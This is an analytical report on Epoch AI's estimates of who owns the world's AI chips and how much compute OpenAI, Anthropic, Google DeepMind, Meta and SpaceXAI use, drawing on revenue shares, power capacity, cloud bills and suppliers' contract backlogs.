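That total is close to Nvidia's "about half", but the two cover different companies. For most of 2025, Nvidia's figure left out Meta and included Oracle. Without Meta, the analysts' figures add up to only 37 per cent, and Oracle presumably had less than 8, so the large cloud companies' share is at least 5 points below half. Epoch AI closes most of the gap by raising the shares of Oracle, Amazon and Google for 2025. Its rounded yearly figures still give the four cloud companies only 46 or 47 per cent, probably in part because it scaled all the shares down for the last quarter, to a total of 53 per cent with Meta included.

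Capital spending can be used to check the estimates for the two companies that rely mostly on Nvidia. Meta's capital spending was $72 billion in 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was roughly $200 billion. If Meta's share of that revenue had stayed at 11 per cent, it would have paid Nvidia $22 billion, or 31 per cent of its capital spending. Epoch AI found that this proportion was lower than in 2024, which seems wrong for a company whose spending was growing because of AI. A 13 per cent share means $26 billion, or 36 per cent of capital spending, which fits better. Meta had also announced plans to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs in 2024, about 12.5 per cent of the estimated total, though it never confirmed the purchases.

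Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, which gave shares of about 18 per cent for Microsoft and 11 per cent for Meta in 2025, each a little below the share it adopted. It considers the results consistent, which is fair given how rough they are. But the 3-point gap for Microsoft is a seventh of its adopted share, so small differences between these companies don't mean much.

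The same check doesn't work for Google, which also spends heavily on its own chips, or for Amazon, which also builds warehouses. Epoch AI instead relies on press reports that each company had ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell systems by January 2025. That amount is about 5 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the year, so neither company's share is likely to have collapsed, although some of the orders were later delayed or cancelled.

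The estimate for Oracle is the least certain of the five. Its capital spending was about half of Meta's, which would suggest a 6 per cent share. But Oracle leases its buildings and says that the vast majority of its spending goes on equipment, so Epoch AI raises the share to 7 or 8 per cent. That would mean just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. This total is plausible, since Oracle's largest AI project, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had about 250,000 H100e installed by September and Oracle has other AI customers to serve.

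A share of revenue still isn't quite a share of chips, because the largest customers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and pay a fraction d less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys more chips than the average dollar by a factor of:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50 per cent and d between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06. Microsoft's 21 per cent share of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22 per cent of the chips. Epoch AI applies these shares only to chips for markets outside China, because American hyperscalers have no use for the weaker versions Nvidia made to comply with export controls.

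### Owners with better evidence than a revenue share

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is one of two smaller owners that have published enough for a direct estimate. It reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the added power by the added GPUs gives 1,472 watts per GPU, close to the 1,454 watts Epoch AI calculates from the specifications of an H100 server. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only power, which reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converts that into about 781,000 H100e in operation, or about 850,000 including chips awaiting installation, by assuming that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

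For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI uses its own estimates of the two Colossus data centres, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. This figure mostly counts chips in operation, while the hyperscalers' figures count chips sold, so the comparison slightly understates SpaceXAI's holdings. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI credits all of it to SpaceXAI for simplicity.

### TPUs, Trainium, AMD and Huawei

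Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 financial year, and about 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors. Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. Nobody publishes a price for TPUs, so Epoch AI estimates what each version costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin:

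price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. A 60 per cent margin brings the price Google pays to about $12,000, although one research firm put it at $8,000. This gives an estimate of about 2 million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025. Their total computing power depends heavily on which versions Broadcom was making, and Epoch AI relies on conversations with experts to estimate that. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data, a January revision raised the number of TPUs by 5 per cent but their total compute by 36 per cent, because it assumed a faster switch to newer versions.

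Epoch AI's estimate for Amazon relies little on revenue. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Epoch AI had previously estimated 2.5 million, based on the size of Amazon's data centres and guesses about how much of the fleet those data centres held. At 0.66 H100e per chip, the correction removed about 730,000 H100e, more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which Amazon launched in December 2025, because it lacks evidence about that chip.

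For the period through 2025, Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, since it knows of no completed sales to outsiders. AMD sells its chips more widely, but little is known about the buyers. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half the units of AMD's main AI chip, Microsoft 30 per cent and Oracle just over 10 per cent. Epoch AI suspects that the Meta and Microsoft figures are somewhat high, and for 2025 it puts Meta's share at 30 to 60 per cent. This uncertainty has little effect on the totals because AMD ships much less computing power than Nvidia. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts AMD's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 226,000 H100e, against 2.96 million for Nvidia.

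Huawei's numbers come from outside analysts, who disagree. Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, close to a detailed estimate by SemiAnalysis. The US Commerce Department gave a figure of 200,000, which may cover only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. The companion sales dataset also includes chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, but their combined computing power is tiny by comparison. Neither dataset covers chips designed by Meta, Microsoft or smaller designers, which Epoch AI thinks make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI compute.

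### Who owns the total

By the end of 2025, vendors had sold about 20 million H100e. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates. The second and last rows are remainders, calculated by subtraction.

| Owner | H100e sold by end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | about 9.2 million | 46% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | about 1.1 million | just over 5% |
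| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.3 million | 16–17% |

Google leads because of its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million H100e (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). That range alone would put Google's share of the total anywhere from roughly 22 to 27 per cent. Converting to H100e adds uncertainty that the interval doesn't include. Epoch AI notes that the unit is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck, and less accurate for work that depends on memory.

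Epoch AI has described the five hyperscalers' combined share as "over 60 per cent", "about two-thirds" and 71 per cent. The last two differ mostly because of an error in the early version of the ownership data. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), that version did not properly subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" group, so it counted about 1 million H100e twice and inflated the world total by about 5 per cent. The five companies' 14.2 million H100e are 68 per cent of the uncorrected total of 21 million and 71 per cent of the corrected total of 20 million. The uncorrected version appears to be the source of "about two-thirds", up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024, and is also consistent with "over 60 per cent". The methodology gives another figure of around 60 per cent, but for Nvidia chips only. The share of all chips is higher because Google and Amazon own every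 TPU and Trainium in the data.

Epoch AI's current figure is 71 per cent for the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Its launch announcement is still dated 6 April but now gives "over 70 per cent", so Epoch AI must have changed the text after the correction on 15 April.

The estimate for China consists of about 710,000 H100e from Huawei and 400,000 from Nvidia, plus a few AMD chips. It leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI later estimated that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Adding them would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 14 per cent. It wouldn't lower the hyperscalers' share, because Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled chips came from the "Other" group.

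"Other" is a remainder, so any error elsewhere in the estimates changes it, as the Oracle mistake showed. Epoch AI thinks neoclouds may own most of the Nvidia chips in it. It also includes scientific laboratories and companies that buy chips for themselves, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Nvidia attributes about 15 per cent of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", its marketing term for projects that build a country's own AI capacity. Companies own most of these projects, and many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the two categories together would count some chips twice. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that sovereign AI revenue more than tripled in the quarter to October 2026, so this little-known part of the market is probably still growing fast.

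### Chips sold and chips in operation

The sales total includes chips still on their way to a data centre or waiting to be installed. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by the end of that year it was getting some systems running within weeks of gaining access to a building.

Epoch AI allows for this deployment lag by using an earlier sales total. With a lag of one quarter, the chips operating at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e. With a lag of two quarters, the total is about 12 million. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 were about 4.5 million H100e on Voronoi's figures, close to 25% of everything sold since 2022.

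The lag makes little difference to the owners' shares if they all install chips at about the same speed, but it matters when the numerator counts only chips in operation. A developer running 1 million H100e has 5 per cent of all chips sold, but 6 per cent of those in operation if the lag is one quarter and 8 per cent if it is two. One quarter is a reasonable central assumption, given CoreWeave's experience and the time servers spend with assemblers, but CoreWeave is only one company and may be faster than most.

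The sales total also leaves out chips that vendors haven't sold yet. Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025, about 30 per cent of a quarter's sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives an older world total of "more than 15 million" H100e. That total is probably lower mainly because Nvidia's figures then ran only to October 2025.

### TPUs sold outside Google

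Counting every TPU as Google's stops being accurate in 2026. Broadcom has reported $21 billion of orders from Anthropic for TPUv7 chips, separate from the TPUs that Anthropic rents through Google Cloud. Epoch AI found no sign of deliveries in 2025, so the figures for that year need no change. In March 2026, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described a good start towards 1 gigawatt for Anthropic that year. At about 1,700 watts of IT power per chip, 1 gigawatt is roughly 600,000 TPUs, or 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI expects that Anthropic would then own 10 to 20 per cent of the TPUs made in 2026, and plans to revise its allocation.

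These sales also make it harder to estimate chip counts from revenue. At $12,000 each, $21 billion would buy 1.75 million TPUs, about three times as many as fit in 1 gigawatt, so the orders presumably include whole systems or deliveries after 2026. Dividing Broadcom's revenue by the price of a bare chip would then give too many TPUs. Continuing to credit them all to Google would also overstate Google's share.

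### Owning chips without using them

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) says the dataset tracks "ownership, not usage", so chips that Microsoft rents to OpenAI count as Microsoft's. Most hyperscalers divide their chips between cloud customers, their own AI labs and products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says it is "quite unclear" how these three uses rank by size. The 71 per cent therefore can't be read as the share of compute that developers contract out.

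Ownership figures limit how much compute some labs can get from their parent companies. Google DeepMind can get at most about 5 million H100e from its parent's fleet, and Meta's lab can get at most about 2.3 million from Meta's. Excluding chips not yet installed would lower both limits. The ownership data give no comparable limit for OpenAI and Anthropic, so estimates of their compute have to start from other evidence, such as the power capacity of the data centres they rent.

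## Estimates of how much compute each developer uses

OpenAI has published its total power capacity for three successive years. No other frontier developer has done so, so for the others Epoch AI starts from a rival's estimate for Anthropic, the chip fleets of Google and Meta, and the chip counts of SpaceX's data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced the resulting dataset, which covers five developers and includes compute for research, training, and inference (running finished models for users).

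Each estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation like the one behind the chip sales data. The table gives the medians in H100e.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,740,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,580,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
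| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 0.59–0.79 million |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) says that choosing the input ranges involved some guesswork, so these intervals are less rigorous than a survey's margin of error. The dataset leaves out the leading Chinese developers, mainly because Epoch AI knows the American industry better. Microsoft and Amazon also train their own models, but Epoch AI says it knows little about how much compute they use for this.

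The inputs vary a good deal in quality.

| Developer | Published by the company | Leaked, reported or estimated by outsiders | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Power capacity | Cloud bills, used as a check | Which kind of power it meant; mix of chips |
| Anthropic | Nothing the estimate uses | Power capacity, from OpenAI's memo; cloud bills | Share of Trainium2; price per chip-hour in 2024 |
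| Google DeepMind | Google's split between Cloud and other uses | Size of Google's fleet | DeepMind's share of each half |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Broad remarks on spending | Size of Meta's fleet; analysts' remarks on its use | The lab's share; how much rented capacity was running |
| SpaceXAI | Chip counts, power, some expenses | Construction dates from satellite pictures | Progress of one building phase; size of the cloud bill |

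### OpenAI

OpenAI put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and marked the last figure as an estimate. Rounding matters most for 2023, when the true figure could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts.

It is unclear whether OpenAI meant IT power or the total power of the buildings. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90 per cent chance, because the industry quotes it more often and because the other reading would leave OpenAI with just over 1 million H100e, which seems too few. The simulation also allows for errors in OpenAI's own figure and leans slightly upwards. Together these adjustments nearly cancel out:

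1,900 MW × 0.99 × 1.04 ≈ 1,950 MW of IT power

Estimating the number of chips from power capacity requires knowing the mix of chip models. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia hardware on contracts of several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales, shifted by the lag between sale and deployment. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s needing 1,500 watts each and a million of the older A100s needing 1,000 watts each. The H100s would account for 60 per cent of the total power needed. If OpenAI added 100 megawatts of capacity with this mix, 60 megawatts would power H100s and 40 would power A100s, which is enough for 40,000 chips of each kind.

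The mix of chips strongly affects the estimate because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Under the specifications Epoch AI uses, a megawatt of IT power supports about 690 H100e of Hopper GPUs or 1,210 H100e of Blackwells. OpenAI's 1,950 megawatts would be 1.3 million H100e if every chip were a Hopper and 2.4 million if every chip were a Blackwell. The median estimate of 1.74 million implies an average of about 890 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia began selling Blackwells around the end of 2024, so if chips took longer to deploy, OpenAI would have had fewer Blackwells by the end of 2025 and less total compute. The shift to Blackwell also explains why OpenAI's power roughly tripled in 2025 while its compute more than quadrupled.

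OpenAI's cloud bill provides a fairly independent check. The reported bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of each year, then divides by the price of a chip-hour. This gives 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025 (interval 1.14 to 2.41 million), 6 per cent below the estimate from power. If the bill grew at a steady rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of December 2025, or about $1.70 per hour for each of the 1.64 million H100e, which is a believable price.

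The two estimates agree less closely for 2024, when the bill implies 506,000 H100e and the power figure implies 384,000. Epoch AI prefers the power figure because OpenAI published it for the date in question, whereas a yearly bill must be converted to a rate of spending on one day. This preference seems right, though given the 2024 gap, the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

Nvidia gave another hint in its annual report, where it wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Companies often mention customers this way when they bring in at least 10 per cent of revenue, although Nvidia didn't give a threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so 1.74 million would be about 13 per cent of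 that total.

Virtually all of OpenAI's capacity belonged to cloud companies, so the whole 1.74 million counts as contracted.

### Anthropic

Anthropic had not published its capacity, so the estimate for the end of 2025 relies on a memo that OpenAI sent to its investors. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, which draws directly on the memo, reports that OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and expected it to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Both companies were approaching stock market listings at the time (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it was ahead, so any bias probably made Anthropic's figure too low. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts for 2025.

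Anthropic used Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2. Nvidia and TPU fleets give similar amounts of compute per megawatt, so Epoch AI groups them together at 977 H100e per megawatt. Trainium2 gives only about 754, and Epoch AI estimates, mainly from the size of Amazon's Project Rainier campus, that it made up 52 per cent of Anthropic's power. With a small adjustment for uncertain specifications, the average is:

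0.52 × 754 × 1.01 + 0.48 × 977 ≈ 865 H100e per MW

1,377 MW × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

An error in the Trainium2 share would have only a limited effect on the total. Raising the share from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the total from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The share is also compatible with Amazon's disclosures. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips need about 1.2 gigawatts, so Anthropic would have been using 58 per cent of them, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer.

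Leaked billing figures also suggest that Amazon was Anthropic's main supplier. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* reports, citing a source with direct knowledge, that Anthropic paid Amazon's cloud business $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Sacra, a company research service, puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for those months at $4.38 billion, which would make Amazon's share 61 per cent. Amazon also rents out Nvidia GPUs and sells other services, so these figures don't confirm the Trainium2 share.

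For the end of 2024, nobody has given a power figure, and Epoch AI works from money alone. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending had grown at one steady rate across the two years, it would have stood at about $4 billion a year at the turn of the year. Epoch AI thinks it more likely that growth sped up later in 2025, which lowers the starting point to $3.58 billion. It then needs a price. An H100 on a one-year contract cost a little over $2 an hour during 2024, and Anthropic probably got discounts for longer contracts and used some cheaper chips, so Epoch AI takes $1.95. There are 8,760 hours in a year:

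$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = $3.58 billion ÷ $17,082 ≈ 209,600 H100e

The published median is 209,000, with an interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

In 2025, Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but it spent $6.8 billion on compute, only 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent. Epoch AI's possible explanations are that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, that its chips were cheaper, or that the two companies define compute spending differently.

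Anthropic's accounts became public after Epoch AI had built its estimate. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, so the leaked bill was about 7 per cent too low, well within the range Epoch AI had allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) adds the figure for the first half of that year. Subtracting that figure from the nine-month total gives third-quarter spending, and subtracting the nine-month total from the full-year figure gives fourth-quarter spending.

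| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| July to September 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion |

Anthropic's rate of spending at the end of the year was two and a half times its rate in the first half. If OpenAI's spending grew steadily, it averaged about $22 billion a year in the last quarter, and Anthropic's was 54 per cent of that. Anthropic's estimated compute, at 1.19 million H100e, was 68 per cent of OpenAI's. The two percentages are consistent if Anthropic paid about a fifth less for each H100e, which is quite possible for a fleet that was half Trainium2 and included TPUs. Late growth and cheaper chips can explain most of the conflict, so there is no strong reason to reject the 1.4 gigawatt figure. But this comparison assumes that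 OpenAI's spending grew steadily. If OpenAI also added much of its capacity late in the year, a larger gap remains, and the memo's figure for Anthropic would look high.

Converting spending into compute has become much harder since then because prices have changed. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis found prices equivalent to $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour on long contracts. In 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month. If these are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, Google will pay about $4.50 per H100e-hour, and converting its bill at 2025 prices would give about three times too many chips. Anthropic's bill is hard to convert for the same reason. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a lower profit margin in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in total that quarter.

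### Google DeepMind

For DeepMind, the uncertain part is how Google divides what it owns. Epoch AI starts from its ownership estimate of 4.98 million H100e and reduces it to 3.42 million in operation to allow for the deployment lag. Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to Google Cloud in 2025. Part of the Cloud half still runs DeepMind's models, because Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses. DeepMind's compute is therefore:

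operational fleet × (Cloud share × DeepMind's part of Cloud + other share × DeepMind's part of the rest)

3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) = 3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.57 million H100e

Multiplying the medians only approximates the simulation's median, which is 1.58 million. Google disclosed the half-and-half split but didn't say whether it was measuring power, money or computing speed. The 0.35 and 0.57 are judgements that Epoch AI says required significant guesswork.

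The argument for 0.35 relies on a comparison with DeepMind's competitors. The Cloud half had about 1.7 million H100e in operation, shared between customers who rent chips and businesses that use Gemini. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI to businesses, OpenAI second and Google third, and Epoch AI agrees. Anthropic probably used less than 1 million H100e for all its inference. If Google had less business use than Anthropic, Gemini probably took up less than half of Cloud's compute. This is reasonable, but it assumes that serving Gemini takes about as much compute per customer as serving Claude.

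For the other half, Epoch AI looks at research spending. Alphabet reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", mostly shared AI research, which came to $16.8 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development that year, including about $8 billion on compute, and was using about 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of the year. If DeepMind used a similar amount for research, that alone would be just over half of Google's compute outside Cloud. Consumer uses of Gemini, such as the chatbot and the AI summaries in Google Search, would add to that. However, nobody outside Google knows how the expense was split between compute and salaries, and Google has many other uses for its chips, including advertising, maps and translation.

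SemiAnalysis gives a higher figure, attributing about 40 per cent of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training. None of that would belong to Cloud, so it would take up 80 per cent of the non-Cloud half, leaving only a fifth of that half for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's own split, and uses 80 per cent as the top of its range for everything DeepMind does outside Cloud.

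The estimate of DeepMind's compute depends heavily on both judgements. With both at the low ends of their ranges, 0.2 and 0.4, DeepMind has about 1.0 million H100e. With both at the high ends, 0.6 and 0.8, it has 2.4 million, far more than OpenAI. The estimate for the end of 2024 is even weaker because Google gave no split for that year. Epoch AI instead applied a single share of 44 per cent, which it called "a fairly unprincipled guess," to 960,000 operational H100e.

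Nearly all of this compute comes from a parent company. DeepMind's share excludes the chips Google rents out, so adding its figure to Anthropic's doesn't count the same TPUs twice.

### Meta Superintelligence Labs

The method for Meta is similar, but the company has not given even a rough split of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 1.84 million H100e from Nvidia and 460,000 from AMD at the end of 2025, and that 1.72 million of the combined total were in operation. It assigns 52 per cent of the operating compute, or about 890,000 H100e, to the lab and the rest to recommender systems and other parts of the business.

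Meta said early in 2025 that its core business would take most of the year's capital spending. The lab could still have received more than half of the AI spending, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70 per cent of capital spending went on AI and 51 per cent of the total went to the core business. If the 30 per cent not spent on AI all went to the core business, recommender systems could have used as little as 21 per cent of all spending. That is 30 per cent of the AI spending, which would leave 70 per cent for the lab. Meta's remark is also compatible with a lab share well below half.

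In 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models, which made up about 15 per cent of the AI compute it owned. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast estimated that recommender systems used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs, while SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the compute Meta added that year to the lab. Later in 2025, Meta hired researchers at great expense, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". Epoch AI settles on a range of 33 to 80 per cent and calls its reasoning "vibe-sy". Meta also has good reason to keep its recommenders well supplied, since it credits them with much of the growth in an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year.

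Meta also rented some compute. By the end of 2025, it had reported or rumoured deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius worth perhaps $7 to 8 billion a year once in full operation. Most had probably not started. CoreWeave's customer figures imply that Meta was still paying it no more than $800 million a year in early 2026, about a third of the contract's full rate. Epoch AI therefore gives a 25 per cent chance that Meta was renting nothing at the end of 2025, and otherwise a likely range of $0.5 to 3.5 billion a year. Its median is $1.06 billion, at a price of $1.34 per H100e-hour:

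$1.06 billion ÷ ($1.34 × 8,760) ≈ 90,000 H100e

For simplicity, Epoch AI assigns all of Meta's rented compute to the lab. On that assumption, rented compute was about 9 per cent of the lab's 996,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a plausible range from zero to roughly a quarter. The lab's share of Meta's fleet is a larger source of uncertainty, because it could change the total by hundreds of thousands of H100e in either direction.

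### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus data centres. Colossus 1 held 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells, equal to 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 Blackwells, equal to 278,000 H100e, which brought the total to 554,000 H100e. At that time SpaceX had not begun renting out either site, so Epoch AI assigns all of this compute to SpaceXAI.

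The dates are less certain than the GPU counts. A second phase of Colossus 2 had added another 110,000 running GPUs by April 2026. Epoch AI's satellite-based model shows no sign of this phase in January, so the simulation assigns a one-in-three chance that some of it was running at the end of December.

SpaceXAI also used some compute outside Colossus. In 2024, it rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2, and such contracts often last for years. SpaceX's IPO filing can be used to put rough limits on spending on outside compute. Two expense lines that combine "infrastructure" with cloud computing grew by about $1.85 billion in 2025. Much of this increase probably came from wear on SpaceX's own networks and buildings, because depreciation on its GPUs grew by almost as much that year.

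Those figures are increases, so calculating the total cloud bill requires a starting point. SpaceX spent $1.18 billion on AI research and development in 2024, including salaries and costs at Colossus, and Epoch AI reasons that the cloud bill must have been smaller. The Oracle chips alone would have cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour. Starting from $300 million to $1 billion, Epoch AI thinks a cloud bill of $1 to 2 billion is plausible for 2025, enough to rent 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour. It uses a slightly wider range of 30,000 to 120,000, with a median of about 61,000. This estimate may include smaller sites that SpaceXAI runs itself, so rented compute was at most about a tenth of its 635,000 H100e.

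Epoch AI's launch announcement gives a different total of 615,000 H100e, with an interval of 551,000 to 700,000. This total equals 554,000 plus 61,000, with nothing from the second phase of Colossus 2, so the two versions probably treat that phase differently. The totals differ by only 3 per cent, which doesn't change SpaceXAI's place in the ranking.

### Models that cloud companies serve

Epoch AI follows each developer's accounts, so Anthropic's total includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models, while OpenAI's does not. Including or excluding such chips could change either developer's total by 10 to 25 per cent.

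The accounts differ because a company can be a principal, which is responsible for supplying the product, or an agent, which arranges a sale for someone else. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), Anthropic regards itself as the principal in these sales, while OpenAI considers its net share the more accurate figure. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and on what they argue to the regulator.

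These rules were written for revenue and are hard to apply to compute. For Anthropic, though, the sales handled by cloud partners can be estimated. Anthropic reportedly paid these partners $360 million in shared revenue in 2025, giving them about half of the gross profit on those sales. If the gross margin was between 40 and 80 per cent, the partners received 20 to 40 per cent of the sales, so the sales were worth $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI favours an estimate of roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25 per cent of Anthropic's revenue from inference.

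The cloud-hosted part of Anthropic's compute was only about 10 per cent of the total, because most of the compute went to research and training. Anthropic's filing supports this estimate. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers took at most 44 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025. If 20 to 25 per cent of that was cloud-hosted, the cloud-hosted part was at most 9 to 11 per cent of the total. In May 2026, Epoch AI had suggested roughly 25 per cent and added it to Anthropic's total. The later treatment, which counts cloud-hosted compute within the total, is better because Anthropic's reported bills probably already include it.

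The compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI first put it at about a quarter of OpenAI's own compute, with half as an upper limit, and now describes a quarter as a high estimate. OpenAI's published power figures probably exclude it. The following totals, in H100e, assume a quarter for OpenAI and a tenth for Anthropic.

| Counting rule | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic relative to OpenAI |
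|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each company's accounts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Leave out cloud-hosted use for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 62% |
| Include cloud-hosted use for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 55% |

Counting cloud-hosted use the way each developer's accounts do favors Anthropic in the comparison. Excluding it for both developers is fairest for comparing how much compute each could put into research, because neither can freely move those chips to other work. Including it for both is better for measuring how much of the world's compute runs a company's models. Cloud companies own nearly all the chips in every row, so the choice of rule changes the amount of contracted compute but not whether it is contracted.

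Disputes about revenue can make cloud-hosted use look larger or smaller than it is. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that recording only its net share would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. OpenAI has claimed that its own accounting rules would have removed $8 billion, more than a quarter, from Anthropic's $30 billion annual revenue rate in early 2026. The estimates may differ because Axios's source seems to mean subtracting only the cloud companies' cut, while Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI also subtracted the cost of the compute. Neither percentage measures the share of chips involved.

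After OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their arrangement in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of revenue from the models Microsoft hosts. A count based on revenue would therefore no longer include the chips that run those models, even if Microsoft uses more of them than before. Epoch AI has said it may track these chips as a separate category if they come to account for a large amount of compute, which would avoid assigning them to either company.

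## What cloud and chip suppliers' accounts reveal

A developer's spending on rented compute is revenue for its supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic had published no accounts for 2025 at the time, but most of their suppliers are listed companies that report to investors every quarter. Those reports give the value of contracts signed, the revenue earned and, sometimes, how much of it came from one customer. They cover only contracted compute, because an internal allocation such as DeepMind's involves no sale.

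### Revenue under contract

Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are revenue under signed contracts that a supplier has not yet delivered, often called backlog. The total changes each quarter:

RPO at the end = RPO at the start + new contracts − revenue delivered under contract

If a developer signs a five-year contract worth $10 billion, the supplier's remaining performance obligations (RPO) rise by $10 billion at once, even if construction of the data center hasn't started. That amount starts to fall only when the supplier turns on the chips and earns revenue. If the supplier delivers the compute evenly, it falls by $2 billion a year.

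Short rentals barely appear in suppliers' remaining performance obligations (RPO). US accounting rules let companies leave out contracts expected to last a year or less, and a contract that the customer can cancel freely generally counts only up to the end of the notice period. A three-year contract at $1 billion a month with 90 days' notice would add about $3 billion to RPO rather than the full $36 billion. The $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that Anthropic bought in the third quarter of 2026 may therefore not have appeared in any supplier's RPO.

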